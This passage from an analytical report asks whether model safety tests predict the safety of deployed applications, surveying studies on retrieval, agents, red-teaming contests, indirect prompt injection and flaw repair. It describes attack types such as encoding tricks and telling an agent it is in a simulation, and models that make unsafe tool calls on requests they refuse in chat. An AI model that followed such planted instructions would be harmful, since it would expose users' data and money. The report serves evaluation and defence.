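An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested how retrieval affects a model's safety. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. Each model answered each question once on its own and once with retrieval. For the retrieval answers, a search program picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia to match the question, and the model was instructed to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe.

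Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) on its own and 9.2% (about 514) with the documents. The number of harm categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

The researchers found a harmful answer in only about 5% of the sets of documents, so dangerous information in Wikipedia is unlikely to be the full explanation. The right-hand column of the table covers the other 95%.

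| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | Unsafe answers with harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that models sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes. One model took a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS and produced advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training has less effect on requests to summarize documents because it seldom includes such requests.

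Gemma-7B was an apparent exception because it was bad at the task. It refused to answer 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, and a model that can't find information in its documents will rarely misuse that information.

Retrieval also made some attacks weaker. The researchers used two automated methods to compute jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B without retrieval, and most failed once the model had documents to read. A red team that tested only the model would have overstated the danger from these jailbreaks, as well as underestimating the danger from plain questions.

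This design isolates the effect of retrieval well, since each model answered the same questions both times. It can't show how often a finished product would fail, because it had no guardrails or product-specific system prompt, and the models are now old. Still, 13 of the 17 applications in a Singapore testing program used retrieval, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, so the setup resembles a large share of real products.

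### The same models as chatbots and as agents

Researchers have also compared models in chat with the same models using tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes early work in which attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the same model controlled a web browser, it complied with 74% of direct requests, and a combination of attacks raised this to 100%. In another experiment, a model refused every malicious task in chat, but a web agent built on it did not refuse 46.6% of them. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, also found higher refusal rates in chat than in similar agent tasks, and suggests that developers may have focused refusal training on chat.

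In October, Gupta, Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with five open-weight models (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026). They wrote two matching versions of each request, one for chat and one for an agent with tools from finance, healthcare, education or law. The tools could transfer money, open a patient's record or change a student's grade. They used twenty fixed rules, written in ordinary code, to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected data or left a required approval blank. Each model received 384 harmful requests in each version.

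| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

The last column is the most useful because it leaves out requests that the model would have accepted anyway. Qwen refused about 289 requests in chat but made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of them when it had tools. Command R looks safest partly because it tends not to use tools at all. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used its tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

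The system prompt made a large difference for some models. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to a neutral prompt, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's figure to 49%. The airline writes its own system prompt, so the developer can't know which figure is closest to the airline's case.

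The researchers also looked inside the models for a cause. Earlier work had found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when the model had tools, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling tools. At the airline, this would block legitimate refunds as well as improper ones.

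The experiment is limited evidence of how applications behave, for two reasons. First, the agent versions of the requests name specific tools and the chat versions don't, so the wording changed along with the tools. Second, the experiment counted what the models attempted, which a real application might block. A real bank's software, for example, should reject a transfer with no approval number.

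Neither version involved a real product, so the gap is also between two kinds of model-level test. Developers can close much of it by testing models with tools, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. The result is a strong reason to distrust safety scores from chat alone, but a weaker reason to think every application needs its own test.

### When the customer changes the model

If the airline fine-tunes its rented model by training it further on thousands of old customer service conversations, the developer's test results are for a model the airline no longer uses. The extra training could weaken the model's refusals even if nobody intends it to.

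An and colleagues tested Zephyr, a version of a Mistral model whose makers fine-tuned it and deliberately removed its safety alignment. Without documents, Zephyr gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for the two Mistral models in the test. The comparison is rough because Zephyr may not have started from either of those versions. An airline would worry more about losing safety training by accident, which it could check for by running the same safety test on the model before and after fine-tuning.

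### Do safer models make safer products?

Retrieval changed the models' failure rates a great deal but their order much less. The rank correlation between An and colleagues' rankings with and without documents is about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The three worst models were the same in both. With documents, models also gave unsafe answers to many of the questions they had answered unsafely on their own. The researchers conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it.

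In this data, a model's test result only partly predicted how it behaved once it was given documents. Llama-2-7B ranked first without documents, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with harmless documents it gave unsafe answers 11 times as often as Claude. An airline that picked the winner of the model test would therefore have chosen badly. It would have found Claude by testing the top four models with its own policy documents, without having to test the other seven.

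Chat scores were a much worse guide to how agents behaved. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe tool calls. Mistral refused least often in chat, yet it was safer than Qwen with tools. The rank correlation between the models' safety in chat and with tools is about −0.1, so the chat scores would not have helped in choosing among these five. However, five models are too few to show a general rule, and Command R's tendency not to use tools affects the ranking.

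The evidence for upstream work is better where the test resembles the use. Training against GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 more resistant to attacks on agents, and Clyde became safer when Discord changed models. Models also differed so much in Scale AI's misuse test that adding documents or tools would be unlikely to reverse all the differences. A model that does badly on a test like that is a poor choice for most products, but a good score doesn't show that a product built on the model is ready to launch.

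### NIST's three ways of testing an application

NIST's ARIA program tested complete applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on its pilot, for which five organizations submitted seven applications. These helped people plan trips or meals, or learn about TV series without spoilers. Spoilers stood in for information that an application must keep private.

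ARIA put each application through "model testing", red-teaming and field testing. Model testing meant sending a fixed set of prompts to the application, so ARIA didn't test the underlying models separately. Its results can show whether a scripted test predicts what happens when people use or attack the same application, but not whether a model's score predicts an application's.

The scripts had three prompts for the TV task, five for travel and eight for meals. One prompt was a question about how to make July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian. Red-teamers tried to make the application break its rules, while field testers used it as an ordinary person might. Annotators then read the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) published scores for one application per task. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the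 application won't do its job properly.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task, but the scores for a single application can be compared. The travel planner and the TV guide scored better in scripted tests than when people used them, and the meal planner scored much worse. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the difference by assuming that scores from scripted tests are always too favorable.

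*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes the same scores, offers several explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed problems that the annotators caught, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled what people ask about meals. The overall score is the highest of the three, so eight scripted prompts were enough to give the meal planner an overall score of 6.30.

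The TV guide shows the opposite pattern, with ordinary users giving it a worse score than the red-teamers did. The field testers mainly complained that its answers were unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. They gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but annotators who read the field conversations rated its rule-breaking at 3.26. The annotators also counted information that the application wrongly withheld, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, users can't be relied on to notice every failure, as when Jake Moffatt believed Air Canada's chatbot.

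Greenberg and colleagues counted only 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 conversations for the pilot's three applications. They had no estimates of uncertainty, so some of the differences could be due to chance. To learn whether model tests predict application behavior, NIST would have to put the same prompts to each underlying model and repeat the pilot with many more people. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for this type of evaluation.

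### Singapore's pilot with working products

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, covered products that were in use or about to be. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organizations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from 10 industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for an organization's own staff, and 12 kept a person involved in the work.

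The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check that public-facing applications didn't produce offensive or dangerous content. For most other risks they built test data for each application, and many added red-teaming or simulations to cover unusual cases. The participants advised checking the intermediate steps as well as the final output. At the airline, this would mean checking which passage of the refund policy the search program found. If it found the wrong one, switching to a safer model wouldn't help.

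The pilot's organizers already believed that work on model safety is "necessary, but not sufficient", and they required an outside firm to test the application itself. They also hoped to help create a market for AI testing, which would benefit the 16 firms. The participants' choices are decent evidence that experienced testers don't find general benchmarks very useful for a hospital or a bank. But the published summary doesn't compare benchmark results with what the testers found, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks would have been wrong. Singapore has continued the work as a permanent program, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

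### Right once and right every time

Even without documents or tools, a single score can hide how consistently a model behaves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

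Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that answers any one question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative. For 12 of the models, Kelly and colleagues report how often each succeeded at least once in four tries and how often it succeeded every time. Scores on the first measure ranged from 98.5% to 100%, so a test that required only one success in four would have rated the models nearly equal. Scores on the second ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

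These results concern accuracy, not safety, and the researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is weak evidence about an assistant that mostly reads text. But the distinction applies to the airline. If 1,000 passengers ask in slightly different words whether they can get a refund after a funeral, the airline needs its assistant to answer correctly every time. It can estimate how often that happens only by asking its own assistant the same question in many ways.

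### "AI safety is not a model property"

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that for many harms, the model's behavior is the wrong thing to measure. They give the example of a phishing email, which may ask its reader to click a link before a deadline, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing legitimate ones.

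They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Most questions a bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary biology, and a propagandist can ask a model for accurate news summaries, then add misleading context later. They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as email scanners that detect phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

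The missing ownership check in the airline's refund tool illustrates this argument, because a safety score for the model has no bearing on it. An and colleagues add that context can change what counts as a failure. They treated legal advice as a risk in their test, but it might be appropriate in an application built to answer questions from a collection of statutes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to problems such as accidents and prompt injection. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also say that testing and aligning models isn't useless.

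Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it concludes that developers can't make a model safe against misuse because the model can't tell good requests from bad ones. A model can refuse both, and whether that is sensible depends on how many honest users lose out and how much harm it prevents. Refusing to write any email would be absurd, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, even though a model can't know whether the person pictured consented. Accepting this means that developers have to weigh the trade-off for each kind of request and can't rely on the title's general claim. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a direct reply, similarly concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between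 the two.

The argument about biological weapons is also weaker now. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were in the laboratory. By September 2026 Anthropic had found through testing that its own model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The separate safeguards for Fable and Mythos partly follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, but Anthropic had to test the model to learn that the safeguards were necessary.

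Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to give early warning of new dangers that models make possible, for example by testing whether AI can carry out a whole cyberattack, from gathering information about the victim to hiding the traces. To do that, testers would have to connect the model to hacking tools and instructions, which amounts to building and testing the attacker's application.

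## Do more testers and better tools find more failures?

Webster wants every developer to have testing software, and Longpre and colleagues want outsiders to be free to test. Both proposals depend on extra people or tools finding failures that the existing testers miss. A long list of successful attacks doesn't prove that they do, because a hundred people can report the same flaw in different words.

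### Two thousand people at DEF CON

The public challenge at DEF CON in August 2023 was the first large trial of the idea. In two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the organizers' summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each participant had 50 minutes for a list of 21 tasks.

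The contestants submitted 2,702 results for judging, little more than one each. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the submissions that showed faulty math, 61% of those with false geography and 45% of those with false legal information. The chatbots were much harder to trick into breaking their own rules. These percentages cover only what people chose to submit, so they don't show how often the models failed. The models are also long out of date.

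The most successful methods looked like ordinary use. Contestants asked for a story or a role-play, or spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with them. The organizers concluded that innocent users could do the same by accident and get the answer they wanted to hear instead of a true one. Testing with a crowd of amateurs is a good way to find these failures, since a specialist in jailbreaks may never try confidently stating something false.

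Nobody compared the crowd's findings with what the companies' own testers already knew. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra safety layers, and the data didn't identify which company's model produced each reply. This makes it hard to tell what failed, let alone whether the failure was new.

At the next year's event, participants used the testing software Inspect to report flaws in a single open model, OLMo, as CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel paid cash bounties to people who showed that the model's documentation needed to disclose more. Under that rule, a flaw the documentation already covers earns nothing, so the number of awards is closer to a count of new discoveries than the 2023 percentages are.

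### What regional testers noticed

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tried adding a different kind of tester. It brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries, few of them AI experts. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four models whose names the organizers hid, and had to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks. Another 308 people took part online in December. A response counted as a failure if a trained annotator agreed that it was biased. The figures come from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

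| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 54 | 308 |
| Responses they flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Responses annotators accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted responses per tester | About 25 | About 6 |

Nearly six times as many people produced only 1.4 times as many valid reports, which suggests that the number of participants is a poor measure of an exercise's success. This doesn't prove that the online testers were worse at the task, because they could come and go over 12 days and may have spent less time on it.

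Local knowledge can help testers recognize failures that others would miss. One tester asked for a dialogue among three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told the model to choose suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matched local stereotypes. Someone who had never lived in the region would probably have read a harmless story about remorse. A Thai tester offered a false and insulting explanation of an idiom, and the model repeated it. An English-speaking team could have machine-translated the same prompt and still not known that the answer was wrong.

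Annotators accepted 67% of the responses flagged in regional languages at the in-person event, compared with 49% in English. IMDA treats this as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but cautions that the testers' language skills and other factors may have affected the gap. IMDA's staff and associates scored the English entries, while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones, so stricter scoring in English could produce the same gap with no difference in the models.

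The scoring rules also shaped the results. Testers earned three points for causing a failure with one prompt and only one point if it took three, so it isn't surprising that 86% of accepted failures took a single prompt. No ordinary red team tested the same four models, so the exercise can't show how many of the 1,335 failures such a team would have missed.

### Fourteen countries and seven applications

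Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, is more relevant to the airline because it tested simulated applications. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries had three hours to extract a secret string from each of seven applications, first-come scoring included, in English and in a regional language. Success meant submitting the right string, which removes most of the argument over judging. Everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved them all. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that worked:

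| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the request through wording or choice of language | 48% | 59% |
| Changing characters, spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or other social conventions | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of a legitimate task | 46% | 47% |

Attacks that altered the text worked much better in regional languages than in English, while attacks that posed as legitimate work did about equally well in both. Social and cultural attacks worked better in English. An airline that tests only in English could therefore badly underestimate text-altering attacks and slightly overestimate social and cultural ones.

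One tester got the secret from an application on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English. This is the most quotable result, but also the weakest. IMDA says the tester used the same generic question in both languages, but its earlier summary, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), shows that the English success depended on a more elaborate argument. Two other tests used an identical Khmer question, which failed against one secret string and succeeded against another. With that much chance involved, one person's first try can't measure the gap between two languages.

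### Prize contests for breaking agents

Gray Swan's contests attract skilled attackers. The company sells testing to AI laboratories, several of which sponsor the contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, an agent with access to 100 patients' medical records had to avoid showing them to the wrong person, as the airline's assistant must with bookings.

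The participants could see the agents' replies but not the names of the models. An attack succeeded if the agent broke a stated policy. AI judges made the first decision, and experts at the British and American government institutes heard appeals. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The success rate per user session was 12.7% overall, 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks.

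Afterwards the researchers selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate approached 100% for most models. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked, so these figures apply to a tester who already has a collection of strong attacks, not to a developer starting from nothing.

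A second contest, in late 2025, was harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, using only indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. The attackers had advantages that a stranger writing in a booking note would lack. They could read the conversation up to that point, they knew which action to aim for, and the organizers had asked vendors to turn off separate guardrails.

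Even so, only 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### More attackers or better ones?

For every model in the second contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth would have slowed if participants had been running out of attacks that worked. But this is limited evidence for more testing, because the count includes repeated attacks on the same weakness. The software removed only exact duplicates, so an attacker could change a few words and score again. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, accounted for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all exposing the same problem.

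A few people also did much of the important work. Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked widely, four of which each came from a single person. A bigger crowd is more likely to include such a person, which is an argument for open contests, but it doesn't mean that every additional tester helps.

The researchers found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded. This evidence is limited because most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers, too narrow a range to show what 20 or 2,000 people would find. The success rate per attempt also may not rise when more people join, even if they find more flaws in total.

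How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. In replays, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The first contest showed the same pattern, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. If the airline takes its attacks from a public collection built against weak models, a strong model will pass and the airline will learn very little. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and gave the more dangerous ones only to laboratories and government institutes. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the average developer with only the weaker attacks.

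More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. Across the models in the second contest, the correlation between scores on a hard science exam and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. In the first contest, GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better, so the airline might reasonably expect an upgrade from the same developer to help, though it should still test the new model.

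The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, helped analyze the second contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that when models already resist the attacks in fixed benchmarks, contests show how well they hold up against dedicated human attackers.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with an indirect prompt injection competition that ran into November. The models kept their guardrails this time. Reflection AI, a co-sponsor, says in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the targets are "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds a model in a working agent. This competition was closer to application red-teaming than the earlier contests.

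However, access alone didn't supply the testers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people belong to the community's chat server, but Fredrikson said keeping them engaged took a lot of work. The new platform has beginners' exercises and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become competent without years of experience.

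Prizes go to those who succeed, so they attract people who expect to succeed. The airline can learn from the results what a skilled thief might manage, but it learns little about what its own engineer will find in an afternoon with a free tool.

### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes a much smaller exercise that gives the clearest evidence that extra effort finds more failures. CAISI used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack succeeded if text planted in the agent's data made the agent carry out the attacker's task. The strongest of the benchmark's own attacks worked 11% of the time, so the model looked fairly safe.

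CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments that the team hadn't designed them for.

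Only the attacks changed, while the model and the definition of success stayed the same, so the added testers clearly found failures that the old attacks had missed. The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers one model and one benchmark, and specialists did the work. CAISI doesn't say how many hours they spent, so nobody can calculate how much each additional hour helped.

CAISI also attempted each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. That average covers harms ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

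### What repetition can and can't find

Suppose a planted note has a 5% chance, each time it is tried, of making the airline's assistant reveal another passenger's booking. A tester who tries it once will most likely miss the failure, but ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of triggering it at least once.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the 5% might be an average over conversations that differ in how vulnerable they are. The table shows three ways to get the same 5%, and what happens in each if the tester repeats the attack ten times in every conversation.

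| Where the 5% comes from | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation has a 5% chance of failure | 5% | 40% |
| Half the conversations have a 10% chance, and the rest have none | 5% | 33% |
| One conversation in 20 always fails, and the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

In the last case, repetition doesn't help, but trying the note once in each of ten different conversations brings the chance of finding the failure back to about 40%.

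In CAISI's tests, the share of cases that failed rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, so repetition exposed many failures that a single attempt had missed. The rate would have stayed at 57% if repeating an attempt always gave the same outcome, and practically every case would have failed if each independent attempt had had a 57% chance of causing a failure. About a fifth of the cases did not fail in any of the 25 attempts, and for those cases a new attack would probably achieve more than another 25 attempts.

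Repetition also matters when a tester wants to confirm a finding. Dziemian and colleagues scored each contest attack once, and when they replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A reported attack may therefore be real even if an engineer can't reproduce it on the first try.

### Software against hand-typed attacks

Software should help testers find more failures because it makes attempts easy to repeat. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large advantage for automation. The researchers work at the testing company Dreadnode and studied its puzzle site, Crucible, where people try to make protected models reveal secrets or misbehave. Users could type prompts into a chat window or write a program to send them, and the site confirmed each solution automatically. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271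 attempts at 30 challenges.

People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. The paper says that 5.2% of users automated, but that figure appears to be the share of user-challenge pairs that involved automation. Users tried about four challenges each, which makes roughly 6,600 pairs, and 347 of those involved automation.

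The study's main weakness is that users chose their own methods. Somebody who can write a program to attack a model is probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. The method of sorting sessions made the problem worse. The researchers first labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so a person who gave up after three prompts counts as a failure of manual testing. For less obvious sessions, they used a statistical classifier and two AI judges, one of which marked 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

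Users varied widely in persistence. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts. Only about 2% of attempts succeeded, and 41% of users never solved anything. Automation is valuable partly because it can keep trying after a person would lose interest, so the whole difference shouldn't be put down to effort. But the airline wants to know whether software would help the tester it already has, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the skill and persistence of the people who chose to use it.

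Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and let software carry it out. That is plausible, and on some creative puzzles the people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with software. But users who mixed the two methods solved 63% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 77%. Perhaps the mixed rate was lower because people started by hand and turned to software when a puzzle proved difficult. To find out, researchers would have to assign similar testers to each method at random and give them the same time.

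OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than human red-teamers in the same scenarios, but an ordinary developer can't use it and can't assume a free tool would do as well.

### Counting what is new

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes that red-teaming has no standard measure of success. The studies above support this. Some of their rates count submissions, while others count attempts, sessions or solved puzzles, so they can't be compared to find the best kind of tester.

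The evidence is strongest for varying the attacks and the testers. Attacks written for a particular model found failures that a standard set had missed, and testers from the region recognized failures that an outsider would probably have accepted. Automation allows more attempts, but we can still only guess how many additional flaws it finds for a tester of ordinary skill. The case for using more testers rests mostly on the hope that one of them will be exceptional. None of these studies tested average developers with a free tool, the people Webster's proposal is meant to help.

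The airline could measure the benefit for its own assistant by having two teams test it without sharing notes. Suppose its engineers, using Promptfoo, find 20 distinct flaws, its refund clerks find 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The engineers found two thirds of what the clerks found. If they also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so roughly 5 remain.

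Now suppose only three flaws are on both lists. The engineers have found a fifth of the clerks' flaws, which suggests about 100 in total, of which the teams have found 32. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. It will be too high if the teams look for different things, as engineers and clerks are likely to. But a small overlap is still a good reason to bring in a third team, and the airline would learn more from the overlap than from either team's attack success rate.

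## What happens after a failure is found

A third team might find more flaws in the airline's assistant, but passengers are no safer until someone repairs the flaws. Suppose the assistant has 20 flaws and the engineers have time to repair 8 before launch. If better software helps testers find all 20 instead of only 10, the engineers can repair the 8 worst of the 20 rather than the 8 worst of the 10. That is an improvement, but the assistant still launches with 12 flaws.

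A finding has to go through several steps before it prevents any harm, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | At the airline | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Found | A tester gets a planted note to trigger a refund | Contests and trials, which count successful attacks better than new flaws |
| Reported | The finding reaches someone who can act on it | Interviews, surveys and totals from bug bounties |
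| Fixed | Engineers change the assistant or its refund tool | Repair rates among one testing company's customers |
| Stays fixed | The attack and its variations still fail months later | Histories of a few individual flaws |
| Less harm | Fewer passengers lose money or privacy | Surveys and official warnings, with no comparison group |

### How many flaws companies repair

The best figures on repair come from penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. Cobalt, which sells these tests, has the results analyzed by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. According to the institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), Cobalt's customers had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws that testers found in AI applications, compared with 69% of serious flaws across all tests. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the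 time after pentesting* (2025) gives repair rates of 68% for cloud systems and more than 75% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

The next edition, the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), puts the rate for AI at 38%. That is a big improvement in one year, but AI still has the lowest rate of any type of test. The 2025 edition covers ten years of tests and the 2026 edition only five, so many comparisons between them are unreliable. The AI figures should be less affected, because Cobalt started testing AI applications in 2022 and both periods began by then. But some of the improvement may come from customers repairing old flaws. If a company fixes a flaw in 2026 that it learned about in 2024, the rate goes up even if the company fixes new ones no faster.

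The 2026 edition also says that the typical organization fixes 86% of its high-risk flaws. That figure isn't comparable with the 38% for AI, which pools flaws across organizations. Suppose nine companies have 10 flaws each and fix 9 of them, while a tenth has 200 and fixes 20. The typical company has fixed 90% of its flaws, but only 101 of the 290 flaws overall, or 35%, have been fixed. A fair comparison would need the typical organization's rate for AI flaws alone.

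Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reports that customers fixed serious AI flaws in an average of 19 days, the shortest average for any type of test. This average excludes the 79% that had not been fixed, and Cobalt thinks companies were choosing the easy repairs.

The half-life, the time a company needs to fix half of its high-risk flaws, is a better measure of speed because it accounts for flaws that remain unrepaired. It covers flaws in both AI and other software. In the 2026 edition, the half-life is 10 days for the best companies and 249 days for the slowest tenth. If a company with a half-life of *h* days repairs flaws at a steady rate, the share still open after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). After 30 days, the fast company would still have about 13% of its high-risk flaws open, and the slow one 92%. Both groups start with a similar share of high-risk findings, so most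 of the difference arises after the testers deliver their report.

A large airline would probably be among the slower companies. In the 2025 edition, organizations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to fix a serious flaw, compared with 27 days for those with 100 or fewer. The airline's executives might not know that repairs were slow. In the survey that accompanied the 2026 edition, 57% of top executives said their organization consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the security work agreed.

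All these repair rates come from companies that chose to pay for a test, and such companies may be more careful than most. Cobalt also benefits from alarming numbers, since it recommends more frequent testing as the response to unrepaired flaws. Cyentia's analysis is independent, but that doesn't make Cobalt's customers representative of companies in general.

### Why the rest stay open

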